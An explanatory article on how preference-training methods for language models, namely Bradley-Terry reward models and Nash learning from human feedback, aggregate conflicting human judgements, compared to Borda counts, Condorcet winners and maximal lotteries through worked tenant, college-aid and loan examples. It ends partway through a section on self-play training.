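# Borda-like reward models and Condorcet-style equilibria as targets for training AI on conflicting preferences

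## Turning conflicting comparisons into one training target

Preference training begins after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers show people pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person picks, and adjust the model to write more answers like the ones people picked. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the picks to give every answer a score and trains the model to write answers that score highly. When people disagree about what a good answer is, the score settles the disagreement much as the Borda count does, an eighteenth-century method of election by points. A newer family of methods, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the score and trains the model towards the equilibrium of a game. If one answer beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, the equilibrium selects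 that answer. This criterion goes back to Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that treats the choice between such methods as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The definitions below are mostly from that survey, and the example is invented.

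### From choices to a table of win rates

Suppose a tenant asks a model how to tell her landlord that she is leaving three months early, and the model has three possible answers: (a) a finished letter, (b) a short account of what tenancy law usually allows, and (c) a question about the wording of the contract. Ten people rank the answers from best to worst: four rank them a, b, c; three rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, b, a.

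In practice annotators seldom write out whole rankings. They see two answers at a time and choose one. With enough such choices, developers can estimate a win rate for each pair: P(a,b) is the share of people who pick a over b. The ten rankings give these win rates, each for the answer in the row against the answer in the column:

| | a (letter) | b (law) | c (question) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
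| a (letter) | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| b (law) | 0.6 | – | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| c (question) | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.45 |

P(a,b) and P(b,a) always add up to 1, and the margin of a over b is P(a,b) − P(b,a). Answer b has a margin of 0.2 over a and 0.4 over c. Since b beats each of the others by a majority, it is the Condorcet winner. The Borda score in the last column is an answer's average win rate against the other answers, and b has the highest Borda score too.

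Giving each opponent the same weight in the average is a choice. If the annotators had seen b mostly next to c, the Borda score of b would have moved towards 0.7. The comparison distribution is how often the annotators see each answer, and it is set by the developers' sampling, not by the annotators.

A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose the three people who ranked c, b, a decide that a finished letter is more useful to them than the law, so their ranking becomes c, a, b. Now a beats b by seven to three, b beats c by seven to three, and c beats a by six to four. This is a majority cycle, even though each of the ten people still has a coherent ranking.

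### The table as data for a reward model

In the standard pipeline the comparisons serve to fit a reward model, a learned function r that gives each answer one number. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that a beats b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a growing gap pushes the probability towards 1. For every recorded comparison the training procedure adds a penalty

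log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))),

which is small when the chosen answer has much the higher reward and large when the order is wrong, and it looks for the rewards that make the total penalty smallest.

For the original ten rankings, with every pair compared equally often and each answer free to take any reward, the best fit is 0 for a, 0.69 for b and 0.14 for c. (Only differences between rewards matter, so the zero is a convention.) The fit is poor. These rewards imply that b beats a 67 per cent of the time, when the true share is 60, and that b beats c 63 per cent of the time, when it is 70. No three numbers can reproduce the table, because odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model, so if b beats c at 7 to 3 and c beats a at 3 to 2, then b must beat a at 7 to 2, or 78 per cent of the time rather than 60. However, the rewards put the answers in the same order as the Borda scores,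 and Halpern and colleagues give a proof that this holds whenever the reward is unrestricted.

The language model itself enters as a policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference policy is the model as it stood before preference training; let it give the letter half the time and each of the other answers a quarter. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

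The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference policy, and a larger β penalizes that movement less. If nothing else constrains the policy, the best one multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the tenant gets the letter and the legal account about equally often, 39 per cent of the time each. With β = 5, she gets the legal account 89 per cent of the time. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the larger β turns a modest lead in the fitted scores into a large difference in how often the model writes each answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but still fits a single policy to all the comparisons, using the same kind of loss function.

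### The table as a game

Nash learning starts from the same win rates but never fits a reward. It uses a game in which two players each choose an answer, and the payoff is the margin between the two answers. A player who chooses b against c gains 0.4, and the opponent loses 0.4. Players may also randomise. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average margin. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

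In the original ten rankings, b beats every other answer, so the only maximal lottery gives b every time. The two targets select the same answer here and differ only in how they reach it.

After the three people change their minds, the two targets favour different policies. The Borda scores become 0.55 for the letter, 0.50 for the law and 0.45 for the question, so a reward model with a high enough β would lead to a policy that almost always produces the letter, although six people in ten prefer the question to it. The maximal lottery gives the letter 40 per cent of the time, the law 20 and the question 40. Each answer has an average margin of zero against that mixture. Halpern and colleagues see a merit in this, because the spread of probability reflects a disagreement that any fixed winner would have to cut off at an arbitrary point. A reader could equally object that the tenant gets only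 one answer, and that which one she gets is now a matter of luck.

In practice, the players in Nash learning are whole policies. Developers train a model against versions of itself, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the reference policy.

### Noise, votes and welfare

The Bradley-Terry model is usually read as a claim that the comparisons came from people who share one underlying standard and apply it with some noise. The win rate of 0.6 for b over a would then mean that each of the ten people picks b six times in ten. In the example, six people instead always pick b and four never do. Both populations produce the same win rate, so a reward model trained on either assigns the same rewards. Averaging removes error when the choices are noisy, but here there is no error to remove, and averaging amounts to deciding whose preference prevails.

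A voting rule takes people's ballots and returns an outcome. It isn't an account of how people made their choices, so it can be better or worse by some standard, but not true or false. The Borda count and the maximal lottery are both voting rules, though the maximal lottery returns probabilities over the options. So a fitted reward can describe people badly and still be a definite way to settle their disagreements.

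A social welfare function combines people's preferences or utilities into one collective evaluation of all the options, rather than just picking a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the economist Kenneth Arrow let such functions use only people's rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Utilitarians want to add utilities, so they need to know preference intensity, which is how much more a person gains from one answer than from another. Win rates don't measure this. If six people mildly prefer the legal account and four badly need the letter, the legal account's win rate is 0.6. It is still 0.6 if the six badly need the legal account and the four who prefer the letter hardly care. Unlike a maximal lottery, a reward model ranks every answer, so when annotators disagree it acts as a social welfare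 function, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list several limits to the comparison with elections. An election has a fixed electorate that can rank a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has an unlimited number of possible answers and each annotator sees very few of them. The annotators also may not resemble the public. Developers want to score answers that nobody has judged yet, which no election does. Many of the exact results about both targets therefore apply to an idealised case with one prompt, a finite list of answers and a fully known win-rate table.

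### Borda, Condorcet and Arrow

Jean-Charles de Borda read his memoir on elections to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet had announced a book on the same subject. Borda complained that a candidate with the most first places may lose to every rival head to head, as the letter does in the original ten rankings. In *On elections by ballot*, he proposed giving points for each rank, in equal steps, because nobody has reason to think a voter places her second choice nearer to her first than to her third. He also showed that the points give the same result as adding up a candidate's votes in all the pairwise contests. Condorcet replied in print in 1785, without naming him. In Condorcet's example, which Barnett sets out in *The French Connection*, 81 voters rank three candidates. Candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B wins the Borda count by 109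 points to 101, because B's lead over C is larger than A's. A would still lose with other point values for first and second place. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, finds no evidence that the two men ever argued the matter out, though later writers have described it as a quarrel.

In 1951 Arrow asked whether any other method would do better, starting from the properties one might want rather than from particular methods. The method should work for any combination of individual rankings and always return a collective ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place that option higher. No single person should dictate the result. The collective order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow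 proved that no method has all these properties when there are three or more options.

The ten people and their landlord problem show the limits of each target. When three of them moved the letter above the law, the same six people still preferred the question to the letter. Yet the Borda scores put the question ahead of the letter before the change (0.45 to 0.40) and behind it afterwards (0.45 to 0.55), so the Borda count violates independence. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a weaker condition that the Borda count does meet, which allows the collective order of two options to depend also on how many options each person places between them. Three people used to place the law between the question and the letter and no longer do, and the Borda count treats the smaller gap as a weaker preference. This relies on Borda's assumption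 of equal steps, which nothing in the rankings confirms. Majority voting on each pair doesn't need that assumption and satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle, as it does here after the change. The maximal lottery is computed from those majorities and doesn't produce a collective ranking.

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and did not regard them as self-evident, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the same is true of training objectives, because choosing a loss function means choosing a rule for collective decisions, whatever the developers intended. Nash learning needs neither a single reward per answer nor the Bradley-Terry assumption. But with Condorcet's 81 voters, a developer who adopts it would let a majority of one between A and B outweigh everything that counts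 in B's favour under the Borda count. Replacing the reward with an equilibrium may therefore exchange one value judgement for another rather than remove it.

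## The college-admissions assistant and the Borda result for reward models

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses an invented case to show how a reward model handles disagreement. A company runs an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college, and trains it on users' choices about which of two answers is more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so most choices go against the answers that mention the grant, and the trained assistant brings it up less often. The majority gets slightly better answers, but poorer students are less likely to hear about aid that could help them pay for college.

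Suppose 80 per cent of the students lose 1 unit when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning the grant is better for the students on average. But each student picks the answer that is better for her, so mentioning the grant has a win rate of 0.2. To match this win rate, the reward model must satisfy σ(r(mention) − r(omit)) = 0.2, so the reward for mentioning the grant is 1.39 lower than the reward for omitting it. If the reference policy mentions the grant half the time, the trained policy mentions it 20 per cent of the time with β = 1, and about once in a thousand answers with β = 5.

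Nash learning would not help the poorer students. With only two answers, an answer's Borda score is its win rate against the other, so the Borda count and majority rule always agree. The answer that omits the grant wins by 80 to 20, so the maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

A more representative sample wouldn't necessarily help either. With these utilities, mentioning the grant raises average utility if low-income students make up more than one in eleven of the population, but it wins the vote only if they make up more than half. If their share is between those two thresholds, a company could poll a perfectly representative sample of students and still train the assistant not to mention the grant.

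### Hidden context

The reward model in this example receives the question and the answer but not the student's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for any information that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. If z is the hidden context and u(a,z) is the utility of answer a in that context, the win rate P(a,b) is the probability, over all contexts, that u(a,z) > u(b,z), with ties counting as half.

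Here z is the student's income, but it could also be the annotator's identity, the day of the week or a lapse of attention. If a developer merges data from annotators who had different instructions, z is the set of instructions behind each choice. The reward model has to give each answer one number, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

If the company recorded students' incomes and included them in the reward model's input, the model could learn to give a high reward for mentioning the grant to poorer students and a low one for mentioning it to richer students, so both groups could get the answers they prefer. But the company would first have to know that its users' preferences differ by income, and the students would have to be willing to reveal their incomes.

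### Why the rewards follow the Borda scores

With three or more answers a reward model usually can't reproduce every win rate, and the Borda result describes how it compromises. Take n answers to one prompt, suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often, and suppose that the developer knows the true win rates. Each pair of answers a and b then contributes to the Bradley-Terry loss the term

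−P(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(b,a) · log σ(r(b) − r(a)).

The derivative of this term with respect to r(a) is σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a,b), which is the fitted win rate minus the true one. At the minimum of the loss, the derivatives for answer a must add up to zero over all its opponents c. This is the first-order condition, and it gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a,c), with both sums over every c other than a.

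The right-hand side is n − 1 times the Borda score of a. So the fitted model can get individual win rates wrong, but it gets each answer's average win rate exactly right. In the original tenant example, the legal account's fitted win rates of 67 and 63 per cent average 65, as do its true win rates of 60 and 70.

It remains to show that a higher average goes with a higher reward. Add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if a had also met itself. The left-hand side is now f(r(a)), where

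f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), with the sum over all n answers.

This function is the same for every answer, and it rises strictly with t because σ does. Since f(r(a)) equals (n − 1) times the Borda score of a, plus ½, answer a has a higher reward than answer b exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This proof follows the short version by Halpern and colleagues.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) · Σ r(a)², because the plain loss may have no minimum. For example, if everyone prefers one answer to all the others, raising its reward always improves the fit. The penalty adds λt to f, which still rises strictly, so the order is the same. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that, without a penalty, the solution is finite and unique (apart from the arbitrary zero point) when the comparisons are strongly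 connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any answer to any other. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) go beyond the order and give an equation, in which an answer's true average win rate equals its fitted average win rate plus λ times its reward.

The theorem has three demanding conditions. The true win rates must be known, which takes unlimited data. Each answer's reward must be free to change independently, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all answers, so a change that improves one reward may spoil another. The comparison distribution must also be fixed, so that every answer meets the same mix of opponents. The mix needn't be uniform, because the proof also works for Borda scores weighted by how often each opponent appears. But if annotators see one answer mostly next to weak rivals and another mostly next to strong ones,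 the function f differs between the two answers, and the fitted rewards correct for the strength of the opposition, which an average win rate doesn't do. Common training practices depart from these conditions, so the theorem is a guide to what real reward models tend towards rather than a description of any of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only method of awarding points by rank that needs nothing beyond the pairwise win rates. Two people with exactly opposite rankings of three answers tie on every pair, whichever answer is in the middle. If a method gives the middle place anything other than the average of the points for first and last, its result depends on which answer is there, which can't be determined from the win rates. Majority rule and the maximal lottery, which don't award points by rank, also need only the win rates, so it is the loss function,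 not the pairwise data, that leads a developer to the Borda count.

Annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and reward models inherit this weakness. After three of the ten people in the tenant example changed their minds, the letter led with a Borda score of 0.55. Three others ranked the legal account first, the question second and the letter last. If these three claim to like the question best, its score rises from 0.45 to 0.60 and it overtakes the letter. The same lie can also help them under the maximal lottery, because it makes the question the Condorcet winner, so the lottery now always selects it. They gain if the value they place on the question is more than a third of the way from the value they place on the letter to the value they place on the legal account.

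### From tournaments to language models

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 to rate competitors from their match results, and gave an algorithm for fitting it, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is usually named, rediscovered it independently in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts how Henry Daniels connected it in 1969 with a calculation now recognisable as a form of PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages.

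Halpern and colleagues find the equality between fitted and actual average win rates in Zermelo's paper and in later work by Bradley and Terry, Lester Ford, Daniels and Thomas Jech. These earlier writers all assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption the link to the Borda count is harmless, since the stronger competitor has both the higher rating and the higher average. The link is more interesting when the model is false. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) used Zermelo's method to turn voters' rankings into shares and argued that it has good properties for this purpose even when its assumption of independent choices fails. A year later Anderson and three co-authors stated the relation between Borda voting and Zermelo's ranking in nearly its present form.

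Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, asked when various algorithms find an optimal ranking as the data grow. They proved that both a version of the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry fit do so under a "low-noise" condition that is weaker than the Bradley-Terry assumption. They found the result for Bradley-Terry more surprising, but it is less surprising given that the two methods order the answers identically when all pairs are compared equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to preference training, where the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly because people want different things. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, includes its own proof that average win rates and Elo ratings, the version of Bradley-Terry used in chess, put competitors in the same order.

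### When the order matches average utility

If people could state their utilities and a developer fitted them by least squares, each answer's score would converge to its average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this as the standard of comparison and prove that a reward model trained only on choices can rank the answers in the same order. Each answer's utility is its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. The orders match if the deviations for different answers are independent draws from the same distribution and the difference between two draws is close to zero often enough. Under these conditions, if answer a has a higher average than answer b, then a beats any third answer at least as often as b does and beats b more than half the time, so a has the higher Borda score.

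This condition is plausible for a tired annotator's mistakes, but not for the grant. Leaving the grant out is worth 0 to every student. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 on average, but 2.2 less than that to four students in five and 8.8 more to the other one. The theorem doesn't cover an answer that a few people need far more than others do.

The reward model can miss the answer with the highest average utility even when majorities favour it. In one example from the same paper, 60 per cent of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer b is valued at 3 by 90 per cent of people, including everyone who likes a, and at 1 by the other 10 per cent. Everyone values answer c at 2. The average utilities are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. Majority votes give the same order, since a beats both of the others by 60 to 40 and b beats c by 90 to 10. But the Borda scores are 0.60 for a, 0.65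 for b and 0.25 for c, so the reward model ranks b first because its large win over c outweighs its loss to a.

Majority rule can also select a strategy that is worse overall. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a model that has three answering strategies and can't tell three kinds of question apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. Strategy A is the best for two of the questions and the worst for the third, strategy B is the reverse, and strategy C always comes second. Suppose A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. A beats both rivals on two questions out of three, so both the Borda and Condorcet targets select it, even though its total is 2 and C's is 2.6. No two people disagree in this example, because the hidden context is the question itself. The paper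 suggests that preference data similarly discourage careful habits, such as going back to check earlier steps, because these habits look worse than a clean, direct answer on most questions, even if they improve results overall.

### What comparisons leave out

Since win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another, no algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons. If the poorer students gained 1 unit from hearing about the grant instead of 10, the average gain would be −0.6, but every student would make the same choice as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the point with an evenly divided population that chooses between a and b, where a is worth 0 to everyone. Either b is worth 3 to one half and −1 to the other, or 1 to one half and −3 to the other. The win rate is 0.5 in both cases, but the average utility of b is 1 in the first and −1 in the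 second. Nash learning has the same problem as reward models because both use the same choices. Zhao and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that even unlimited, noiseless comparisons can leave a trained model well short of the best one available.

Noise in the students' choices helps only to a limited extent, because students who waver between two answers presumably care less about the difference. If each student follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities, the richer students pick the answer with the grant 27 per cent of the time and the poorer students almost always do, for an overall win rate of 0.415. If the poorer students' gain rises from 10 to 100, the average gain across all students rises from 1.2 to 19.2, but the win rate stays at 0.415 because the poorer students were already picking the answer with the grant nearly every time. Procaccia and colleagues prove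 that with just two noisy annotators and two answers, any algorithm's rewards can be arbitrarily far from the annotators' mean rewards, however much data it has. They add that this doesn't contradict earlier positive results, which need comparisons among a larger number of answers.

Developers could ask each person for more than one choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which types of preference a population contains and in what proportions. Asking for the best of three answers also works in some models, and the time people take to choose may indicate how much they care. Developers could also ask for utilities directly, but a student who wants the grant mentioned would then have a reason to claim a gain of 1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences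 could be dangerous.

### How the Borda count compresses strong preferences

The Borda count responds to strength of preference, but in a distorted way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is the average, over everybody, of its percentile in each person's ranking. That percentile is the share of all answers the person likes less, counting ties as half. (Their version also counts the answer's tie with itself, which doesn't affect the order.) Average utility averages the utilities themselves, while the Borda count first replaces each utility with its place in that person's own ranking.

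If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, raising an answer from her average to one standard deviation above it moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Raising another answer from two standard deviations above her average to four is twice the gain in utility, but moves it only from about the 98th percentile to just under the 100th. Because percentiles stop at 100, an answer that someone desperately needs can't count for more than first place.

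Percentiles also depend on which other answers are on the list. Suppose the college example has eight more answers, and the richer students still rank leaving the grant out first, with mentioning it a close second. If the poorer students rank mentioning it first and leaving it out last, mentioning it has a Borda score of 0.91, against 0.80 for leaving it out, so the reward model favours mentioning it. The equilibrium still never mentions the grant, because leaving it out beats every other answer by 80 to 20. If everyone instead ranks the eight added answers below the original two, the score for leaving the grant out rises to 0.98 and the score for mentioning it stays at 0.91, so the reward model favours leaving it out again. What the students gain or lose from the grant can be the same in both cases. As in the tenant example, the Borda count uses the answers ranked between two options as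 a sign of how much people care, which works only if the list happens to contain such answers.

### Two experiments and a method that keeps the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial data. Each answer was a number a between 0 and 1, and its utility was a if it was below 0.8. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either 2a or 0 with equal probability, so the average was still a. The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below the threshold, drops to 0.45 at the threshold and rises again to only 0.55 at the top. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities. A policy trained on them would favor answers just below 0.8 over those with the highest average utility.

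The second experiment, also from 2023, used a public collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, on each half separately and on both together. They measured how often each model gave a harmful response a higher reward than a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response. For harmless prompts, they measured how often its rewards matched human annotators' choices of the more helpful response.

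| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

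The combined model scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. Half of its training labels would usually have favoured the safe response to such a prompt, but the other half were based on helpfulness, and a jailbroken response is often the more helpful one. This is good evidence that merging two standards into one reward has a drawback. It is weaker evidence for the Borda count in particular, because 25.1 per cent is close to the midpoint of 52.4 and 3.7, and many ways of averaging the labels could have produced a similar figure.

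The researchers also had to make the context harder to infer than it was in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness half of that data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and reward models learned to infer from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a policy on any of them.

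The lower rows of the table show the paper's proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of possible utilities instead of one number. The first variant learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and takes the probability that a beats b to be

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical variant learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utility levels. The spread represents disagreement, so it needn't disappear as the data grow. It also yields a warning sign, the share of the variation in utility that the answers themselves explain. For the first variant this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the combination, so the method noticed the conflict without knowing which standard lay behind which label.

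When responses were ranked by mean utility, both variants preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. Safety improved when each response was ranked instead by the 1st percentile of its utility distribution, which penalises responses that people disagree about. For the categorical variant, this cut the rate of preferring harmful responses from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of agreement on helpfulness.

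The same caution would not help the students who need the grant. Even if the method somehow recovered their utilities exactly, mentioning the grant would still lower most students' utility by 1 unit from the baseline, while leaving it out would lower nobody's. The worst outcome is therefore −1 if the assistant mentions the grant and 0 if it doesn't, so it leaves the grant out.

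## Nash learning and a three-way majority cycle

Suppose a man asks a model whether he should lend his brother £2,000. The model has three possible answers: (x) refuse, (y) lend half, and (z) lend all. A hundred people rank the answers as follows.

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 45 | refuse, half, all |
| 25 | half, all, refuse |
| 15 | all, refuse, half |
| 15 | all, half, refuse |

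Sixty of them prefer refusing to lending half, 70 prefer lending half to lending all, and 55 prefer lending all to refusing. Each answer loses to another by a majority, so there is no Condorcet winner. The cycle depends on the 15 people who think half a loan is the worst outcome, perhaps because it would leave the brother still short of money and the man out of pocket. If they ranked half a loan second, it would beat both other answers, and both targets would select it.

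With the cycle, each option's win rates against the other two add up to 1.05 for refusing, 1.10 for lending half and 0.85 for lending all. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives them rewards of 0.27, 0.34 and 0. Lending half leads only slightly, but with a high enough β the trained policy almost always recommends it, even though 60 people in 100 would rather the man refused.

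### The maximal lottery

In the margin game, where the payoff is the margin between the two players' answers, a maximal lottery p is a maximin strategy. This means that its worst average result against any opposing lottery q is as good as possible:

max over p, min over q, of Σ p(a) · q(b) · [P(a,b) − P(b,a)].

Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras and say Fishburn developed it systematically. Other researchers later rediscovered it, so it also goes by names such as von Neumann winner and minimax winner.

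John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. It says that the largest average win one player can guarantee herself equals the smallest amount, v, the other can limit her to. If the players swap places, every margin changes sign but the game stays the same, so v = −v = 0. Some lottery therefore has an average margin of at least 0 against every opponent.

If there is a Condorcet winner c, the only such lottery always draws c. Any other lottery sometimes draws an answer that c beats and otherwise ties with c, so it loses to c on average.

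In the loan example, all three answers must have positive probability, and each must have an average margin of 0 against the lottery. Refusing beats half a loan by 0.2 and loses to a full loan by 0.1, so 0.2 · p(y) = 0.1 · p(z), which makes a full loan twice as likely as half a loan. Half a loan loses to refusing by 0.2 and beats a full loan by 0.4, so 0.2 · p(x) = 0.4 · p(z), which makes refusing twice as likely as a full loan.

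| Answer | Sum of win rates | Borda score | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (refuse) | 1.05 | 0.525 | 4/7 |
| y (lend half) | 1.10 | 0.550 | 1/7 |
| z (lend all) | 0.85 | 0.425 | 2/7 |

The Borda count selects the answer that the equilibrium gives least often. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) note in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that linear programming can find the equilibrium lottery for longer lists of answers in a reasonable time. They also prove that Nash learning and several of its variants approximate maximal lotteries.

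### A fixed opponent or the policy's own answers

Both targets use average win rates, but against different opponents. A Borda score is an answer's average win rate against a fixed distribution of alternatives. If annotators mostly compared answers with lending half, refusing would score highest. If they mostly compared answers with refusing, lending all would score highest, and if they mostly compared answers with lending all, lending half would score highest.

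The equilibrium is defined by comparing each answer with the policy's own answers, so the comparisons change whenever the policy does. If a developer drew the comparisons from the maximal lottery, with refusals four times as common as half loans, every answer would have a Borda score of exactly 0.5, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. A reward model would then give all three answers the same reward. At the equilibrium, no answer does better against the policy than the policy does against itself.

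Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, see a practical advantage in replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates how often annotators would prefer the first to the second. A reward model depends on the policy that generated its training data, so developers have to refit it as the policy changes. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a preference model's estimate doesn't depend on how often annotators saw the pair. With limited data, the estimate will be worse for rare pairs, so the policy can still start producing answers that the preference model compares unreliably.

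### Training against a mixture with the reference policy

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, works as follows.

1. Developers train the preference model on human choices. They can start from a language model that they simply ask which of two answers is better.
2. They construct an opponent between the current policy and the reference policy. Each answer's probability is its current probability to the power 1 − ητ times its reference probability to the power ητ, rescaled to add up to 1. Here η is the step size and τ is the weight on the KL penalty.
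3. They work out each answer's win rate against this opponent.
4. They multiply the opponent's probability for each answer by e^(η · win rate) and rescale. The result is the new policy, and they return to step 2.

The KL penalty applies to both players, so the game has one equilibrium even if the margins allow several maximal lotteries. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. This equilibrium can be far from the maximal lottery. If the reference policy gives the three loan answers equally often, τ is 0.1 and payoffs are win rates, the equilibrium policy refuses 44 per cent of the time, lends half 34 per cent and lends all 22 per cent. Lending half is more than twice as likely as in the maximal lottery. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning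 from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the equilibrium has the same support as the reference policy, so an answer that the reference policy never gives has zero probability, however popular it might be.

Many algorithms for such games only guarantee that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and storing many versions of a large language model is expensive. With Nash-MD, the latest policy converges without averaging. After T rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. With τ = 0.1, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds. The guarantee also assumes that developers can adjust every answer's probability separately, which they can't do with a neural network.

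For language models, Munos and colleagues therefore use an approximation. The policy and an opponent each generate an answer, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of the policy's win rate, minus the KL penalty. A mixing weight sets the opponent, from the policy itself at 0 to the reference policy at 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this weight as a trade-off between self-play and staying close to the original data. Raising the weight also moves the training target from the Nash equilibrium towards a Borda score, because maximising the win rate against a fixed reference policy means maximising a Borda score.

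The researchers tried different mixing weights on a summarisation task and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the summaries. With a weight of 0.125, the model's summaries beat those of a standard RLHF model 59.8 per cent of the time. Pure self-play won 48.9 per cent of the time against the same model, and training against the reference policy alone won only 14.8 per cent. The last result is weak evidence against the Borda count, since the RLHF model also had a Borda-like target and did far better. Munos and colleagues don't claim that their method is superior, because the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality and they hadn't tuned the settings. The experiment also couldn't show how either method handles disagreement between people, because a single model judged all the summaries.

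### Training one model against its own samples

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) relies on the symmetry of the game. Two players who begin with the same policy and follow the same learning rule will always make the same changes, so a developer needs to train only one. In each round of the paper's method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, the policy produces several attempts at a task and a judge compares them. Each attempt's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy.

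In the loan example, suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities and each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(5 · average margin). In the first round, half a loan has the best average margin, 0.07, and also the best Borda score. After the update, the policy refuses 37 per cent of the time, recommends half a loan 44 per cent and a full loan 19 per cent. Because the policy now recommends half a loan so often, refusing has the best average margin, also 0.07, and half a loan's has fallen almost to 0. Later, once refusals dominate, recommending a full loan has the best average margin.

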